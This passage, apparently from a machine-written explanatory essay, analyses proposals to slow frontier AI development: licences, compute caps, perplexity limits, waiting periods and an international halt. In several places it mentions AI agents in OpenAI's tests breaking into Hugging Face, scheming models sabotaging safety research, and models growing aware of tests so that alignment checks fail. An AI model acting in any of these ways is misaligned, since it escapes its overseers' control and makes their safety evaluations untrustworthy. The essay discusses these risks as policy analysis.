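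Florida's attorney general went further and asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties approve its safeguards. If a judge granted the order, OpenAI would have to convince outsiders before continuing, much as it would with a safety case. Mowshowitz does not know whether the lawsuit has merit.

### Releasing less

A developer can also release a model to fewer people, or with some abilities blocked. OpenAI did both with Astra because of its skill at cyberattacks. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI has since opened a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to customers of the Daybreak Red programme, after the model found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser (The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent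 Attacks* (2026)).

The argument for this is partly about timing. Lehane describes a limited period in which the most capable models can help defenders strengthen important systems before powerful hacking tools spread. If OpenAI kept such a model entirely to itself, other companies' software would stay vulnerable until someone else built a similar one.

The developer also has less to prove when only a small group has access. If one person in 100,000 would use a model for a serious attack, ten million users would include about 100 attackers, while 500 users would include an average of 0.005, even before any vetting. The developer would still have to show that outsiders can't get in. It can't safely assume this, since an unauthorised group reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor.

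Restricting customer access does little to reduce the risk from misalignment. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests, with no customers involved. A company could go further and use a model only for safety research, which would at least direct the benefits toward reducing the risk, but it would still have to rule out sabotage by the model.

### The danger of looking approved

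The best argument for all these measures is that governments and companies can start with the evidence they have. They don't have to settle whether the chance of scheming is 25% or 1% before requiring incident reports or letting METR read internal documents. The measures also help develop what a stricter system would need, including experienced auditors, common tests and a record of what has gone wrong. If a government required high-assurance safety cases tomorrow, it would have few people qualified to review them.

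The main argument against these rules is that they can make a high risk look approved. The public may not notice that an audit covered only a company's procedures. Suppose 95% of safe companies and 80% of dangerous ones would pass an audit. If a company has a 10% chance of being dangerous before the audit, passing lowers that chance only to about 8.6%. A politician who was reassured by the pass and dropped a tougher bill might leave everyone less safe than if there had been no audit.

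Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who left OpenAI in 2024, thinks something like this is already happening. He told the Associated Press that the companies' talk of safety was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will that had built up (Los Angeles Times). AI Central also suspects a commercial motive, because rules modelled on what the largest developers already do would cost smaller competitors more.

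The record so far gives some support to both sides. In September, OpenAI began supporting some of the California bills it had opposed, citing the recent jump in capabilities. The same month, the White House accepted a voluntary accord weaker than the one the companies had requested. Auditors could reduce the danger of false reassurance by stating how much risk remains, as well as whether the company followed its rules. If they wrote "the controls work as described, and we still think there is a 5% chance of catastrophe", their report would be hard to mistake for approval.

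## Rules that would slow or stop development until a case exists

If no developer can make a high-assurance safety case and none will wait alone, a rule that makes developers wait has to apply to all of them. Such a rule would remove the main disadvantage of waiting, which is falling behind competitors. Greenblatt's forecast is about companies acting on their own, and he allows that regulation or strong coordination could change the outcome. In January 2025 he thought this unlikely, because with short timelines a government would have to recognize the danger and act on it very quickly.

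### A licence that nobody can get

Under a licensing rule, a developer may not train or use a model above some level of capability until a regulator accepts its argument that the model is safe. Drug approval works this way, and Karnofsky would recommend something similar to governments. When a regulator rejects one drug, others still reach patients, but if no AI developer can make an adequate case, the regulator has to reject every application, and the licensing law has the effect of a moratorium.

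Anyone who accepts Greenblatt's bar should accept that the law's purpose is to halt development when nobody can meet it. A rule that was waived in that situation would fail when the danger was greatest. Opponents can fairly object that a legislature might pass a moratorium without realising or admitting it, which is a good reason to debate the bar openly before setting it.

A licence has an advantage over a plain moratorium because it specifies what would end the wait. This gives a company that wants to proceed a reason to pay for the missing evidence. But if the company expects nobody to meet the requirements for 20 years, it may do better to spend the money lobbying for a weaker standard.

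A power to block dangerous models is similar to a licence but puts the burden of proof on the regulator. Under a licence, a developer can't release a model in Karnofsky's grey zone, because nobody can show that it is safe. If the regulator instead has to show that the model is unsafe, the developer can probably release it. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that the government be able to block models it deems unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The effect of such a law on grey-zone models would depend mostly on whether the developer had to prove safety or the government had to prove danger.

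The table compares the main proposals. One comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction.

| Proposal | What triggers the limit? | What must developers do? | How would anyone check? | Who suggested it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | A model above a set capability | Wait until a regulator accepts their safety argument | The regulator reviews the argument | Karnofsky |
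| Common limit | A low enough perplexity score, along with other measurements | Go no further until monitoring improves | Not specified | Pachocki |
| Waiting period | A new frontier model | Keep it out of work on its successor for 60 to 90 days | Embedded evaluators | Amodei |
| International halt | Training above a compute cap, or banned research | Stop | Tracking chips and checking their use | MIRI |
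| Risk budget | The industry's total estimated risk | Stay within 0.25% for all time | Estimates by trusted experts | Greenblatt |

### Caps on computing power

A compute cap limits how many arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. Existing laws use the number of operations only to decide which developers have extra duties. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶. Regulators like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips that are hard to hide.

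A fixed cap on training compute becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. If developers need only a third as much compute with each passing year to get the same result, after four years a training run at the cap would achieve what initially took 81 times as much compute. To hold capability steady, the regulator would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would extend the restriction to smaller companies. Developers can also improve a finished model without using training compute, by letting it reason for longer, giving it better tools or running many copies together.

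### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests measuring what training achieves instead of what it uses. His measure is the logarithm of perplexity, which developers calculate on text the model has not seen before:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln P(token | the tokens before it)

*N* is the number of tokens in the text. A model that predicted every token with certainty would score zero, so lower scores are better. OpenAI tests its models on code from its internal codebase. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives several of the scores. The table converts them, assuming natural logarithms, into the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among.

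| Model | Log-perplexity | Equally likely choices | What OpenAI saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful chains of thought |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown, but OpenAI expects major new abilities |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. They would then set another limit. He also wants shared standards for attacking safety cases to find their flaws before anyone first uses such models, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. He has not said what the first limit should be or when it should start (The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief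 scientist urges industry limits on AI development*). He also has not said how to measure the milestone or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

Unlike most tests, Pachocki's limit would tempt a company to cheat to get a worse score. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, notes that the score depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose the logarithms for a passage add up to 690 and the limit is 0.70. If the model splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, it scores 0.69, which is below the limit, and fails. If it uses 900 longer tokens, it scores 0.77 and passes, though it predicts the passage equally well. Regulators could prevent this by measuring the score per character. A company could still train on less text of the kind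 used in the test, or choose a test that suited it, so an outside body would have to hold the test text and keep it secret.

A developer could also obey the limit while making its model more capable in other ways. Perplexity measures only pretraining, and chains of thought make a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that period, including its first reasoning models. Pretraining has improved quickly since then, so a limit would have more effect now.

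Pachocki acknowledges most of these problems. He also says that nobody knows the lowest possible score, and that smaller improvements will bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach it (Mint's *Explained*). A small mistake in setting the limit could then make a big difference. Mowshowitz still thinks every developer should publish its scores, even if outsiders can at first only compare models from the same company. He points out that Anthropic prefers tests of capabilities but has not named a specific alternative.

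### "Pacing the Frontier" and the extra year or two

Many employees asked for a slower pace before their companies did. By 28 July 2026, 1,134 people, including Pachocki, had signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", 267 of them anonymously. A saved copy of the list shows 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google (akrolsmir, 2026). The letter does not bind any company, but it shows that a slowdown has support among the people who would have to carry it out.

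In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to improve alignment. He proposes embedded evaluators, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with China, but he does not want companies to stop training.

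In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for legislation. He calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. According to Common Dreams, the outline would require companies to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, and to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. These thresholds could work like Greenblatt's bar if they required strong evidence of safety, or have little effect if they only required passing tests.

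The outline's most specific limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a new model could help build its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version with an exemption for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Even if a model could build its successor instantly, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, compared with 26 under Anthropic's rule. But the wait doesn't limit how much more capable each generation is than the last. Anthropic's exemption also lets a scheming model start immediately on safety research, where Greenblatt most fears sabotage.

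### A halt, or a budget for risk

MIRI's governance team has drafted an international agreement that goes much further. The United States and China would lead a coalition that caps the size of training runs and bans research that moves towards superintelligence or makes cheating on the agreement harder to detect. Inspectors would track AI chips and check their use. People could keep using current AI. The halt would last until development could continue without catastrophic risk. Chips are easier to monitor than research, since a few people can develop an important idea without a large data centre.

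Greenblatt's ideal is closer to the cap-and-trade systems that some governments use for pollution. The whole industry would get a budget of about 0.25% existential risk, and companies could presumably trade shares of it. If one company could reduce its risk cheaply and another could not, the second would pay the first to do so.

Pollution caps usually renew every year, but this budget would have to last forever. If one company used all of it on a single model, nobody could build another dangerous model. Regulators can also measure chimney emissions, but the amounts these companies traded would rest on expert opinion. By Greenblatt's own estimates, the first TEDAI would probably exceed the budget many times over, so the budget would also amount to a moratorium until there was much stronger evidence of safety.

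### The politics in December 2026

Greenblatt observed in January 2025 that almost no company publicly showed much interest in coordinating a slowdown. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI's representatives have since said they talked to Anthropic and Google about pausing development. Lehane calls for mandatory national rules and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. He writes that companies should slow down if they can't otherwise meet a safety standard. But Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

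The US administration has refused to provide that support. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "hoax" designed to help China, and responded to Amodei's first essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". In September, however, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could warn one country of an accident in the other, but it wouldn't limit what either country builds.

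Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), which makes legislation more likely. Trump could still veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds majority in each house.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. The ban would apply even if a developer made an excellent safety case, so in that respect it is stricter than a licence. Amodei's outline is less strict, and some AI safety experts told Common Dreams that it would not stop the most dangerous advances. A law that allowed development only after a company proved it was safe would fall between the two.

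### Objections to a slowdown

The most obvious danger is that other developers keep going. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei says American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies alone slowed to half speed, they would lose a nine-month lead in 18 months and delay their own progress by only nine months. The "extra year or two" is therefore more than the United States could usually gain without losing its lead, unless China slowed down too.

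Amodei would try to keep China behind with export controls on chips, protection against theft and barriers to distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures might lengthen the American lead, but they also give China a reason to see the plan as an attempt to hold it back. MIRI's draft would restrict both countries, which is fairer to China but depends much more on its cooperation.

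A country that signed an agreement might also cheat. An H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would take almost eight years to finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations, while 10,000 chips would take about nine and a half months. If algorithms became nine times more efficient over two years, the larger cluster could get the same result in about a month. Inspectors would therefore have a good chance of catching a violation early in a halt, but they would have to find smaller and smaller clusters as the halt went on. This is a reason to restrict research as well as chips, as MIRI proposes, even though research is harder to police.

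Others worry about who would hold the power to stop development. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that the regulator is the weakest point of Amodei's plan, because Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could stop development. Le Pogam also expects the leading companies to write rules that keep competitors out. Lehane had argued in September that these companies already set their own rules, so public standards and independent checks would spread power more widely. This answers Le Pogam's concern about companies better than his concern about officials. If a government stopped private companies but secretly continued its own project, it would create the risk of a power grab, which a safety case is supposed to rule out.

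Delay could also mean that people die whom AI would have saved. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. By Greenblatt's figures, a year's delay would save lives on average if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than about 1.5 percentage points, even if AI would have prevented every death in the world for that year. If AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, a reduction of 0.15 points would be enough. Someone who thinks the risk is already below 0.15% should reject the delay, but many AI safety researchers think it is far higher.

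A slowdown may also be hard to end well. If chip factories kept running while a cap on training was in force, developers could suddenly scale up training when the government lifted the cap. If the law set no condition for ending the slowdown, companies and politicians would argue every year about whether to end it, and those in favor would need to win only once. Requiring a safety case would set a clear condition, but the regulator would still have to resist pressure to accept a weak case.

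### What the extra time would have to deliver

Extra time would be most useful when AI can speed up safety research but cannot yet seriously sabotage it. On Greenblatt's optimistic assumptions, his four years would produce about five years' worth of safety work, not counting the extra help from AI that makes research ten times as fast. Two more years with AI that makes research three times as fast would each be worth two years of ordinary work, raising the total to about nine.

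This calculation assumes that models stop improving while the research continues, but under Amodei's plan they would keep improving, only more slowly. The Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki expects current methods of checking alignment to work less well as models become more aware of tests, and that he thinks there could be many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Some of the extra safety work would then go into replacing methods that had stopped working.

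A delay would most predictably benefit security. The SL5 Task Force hopes to make top-level security reachable by 2028 or 2029, so a two-year delay could let companies meet a deadline they would otherwise miss.

Nobody can plan for scheming in the same way. If each year of research had a 10% chance of producing a method that could rule it out, two extra years would give a 19% chance, and success would become more likely than not only after seven. A fixed delay could easily end before the method existed, while a rule requiring a safety case would make developers wait until they had one. Researchers would also have to test the method on a model that was really scheming, and a slowdown that kept models at their present level might not give them one.
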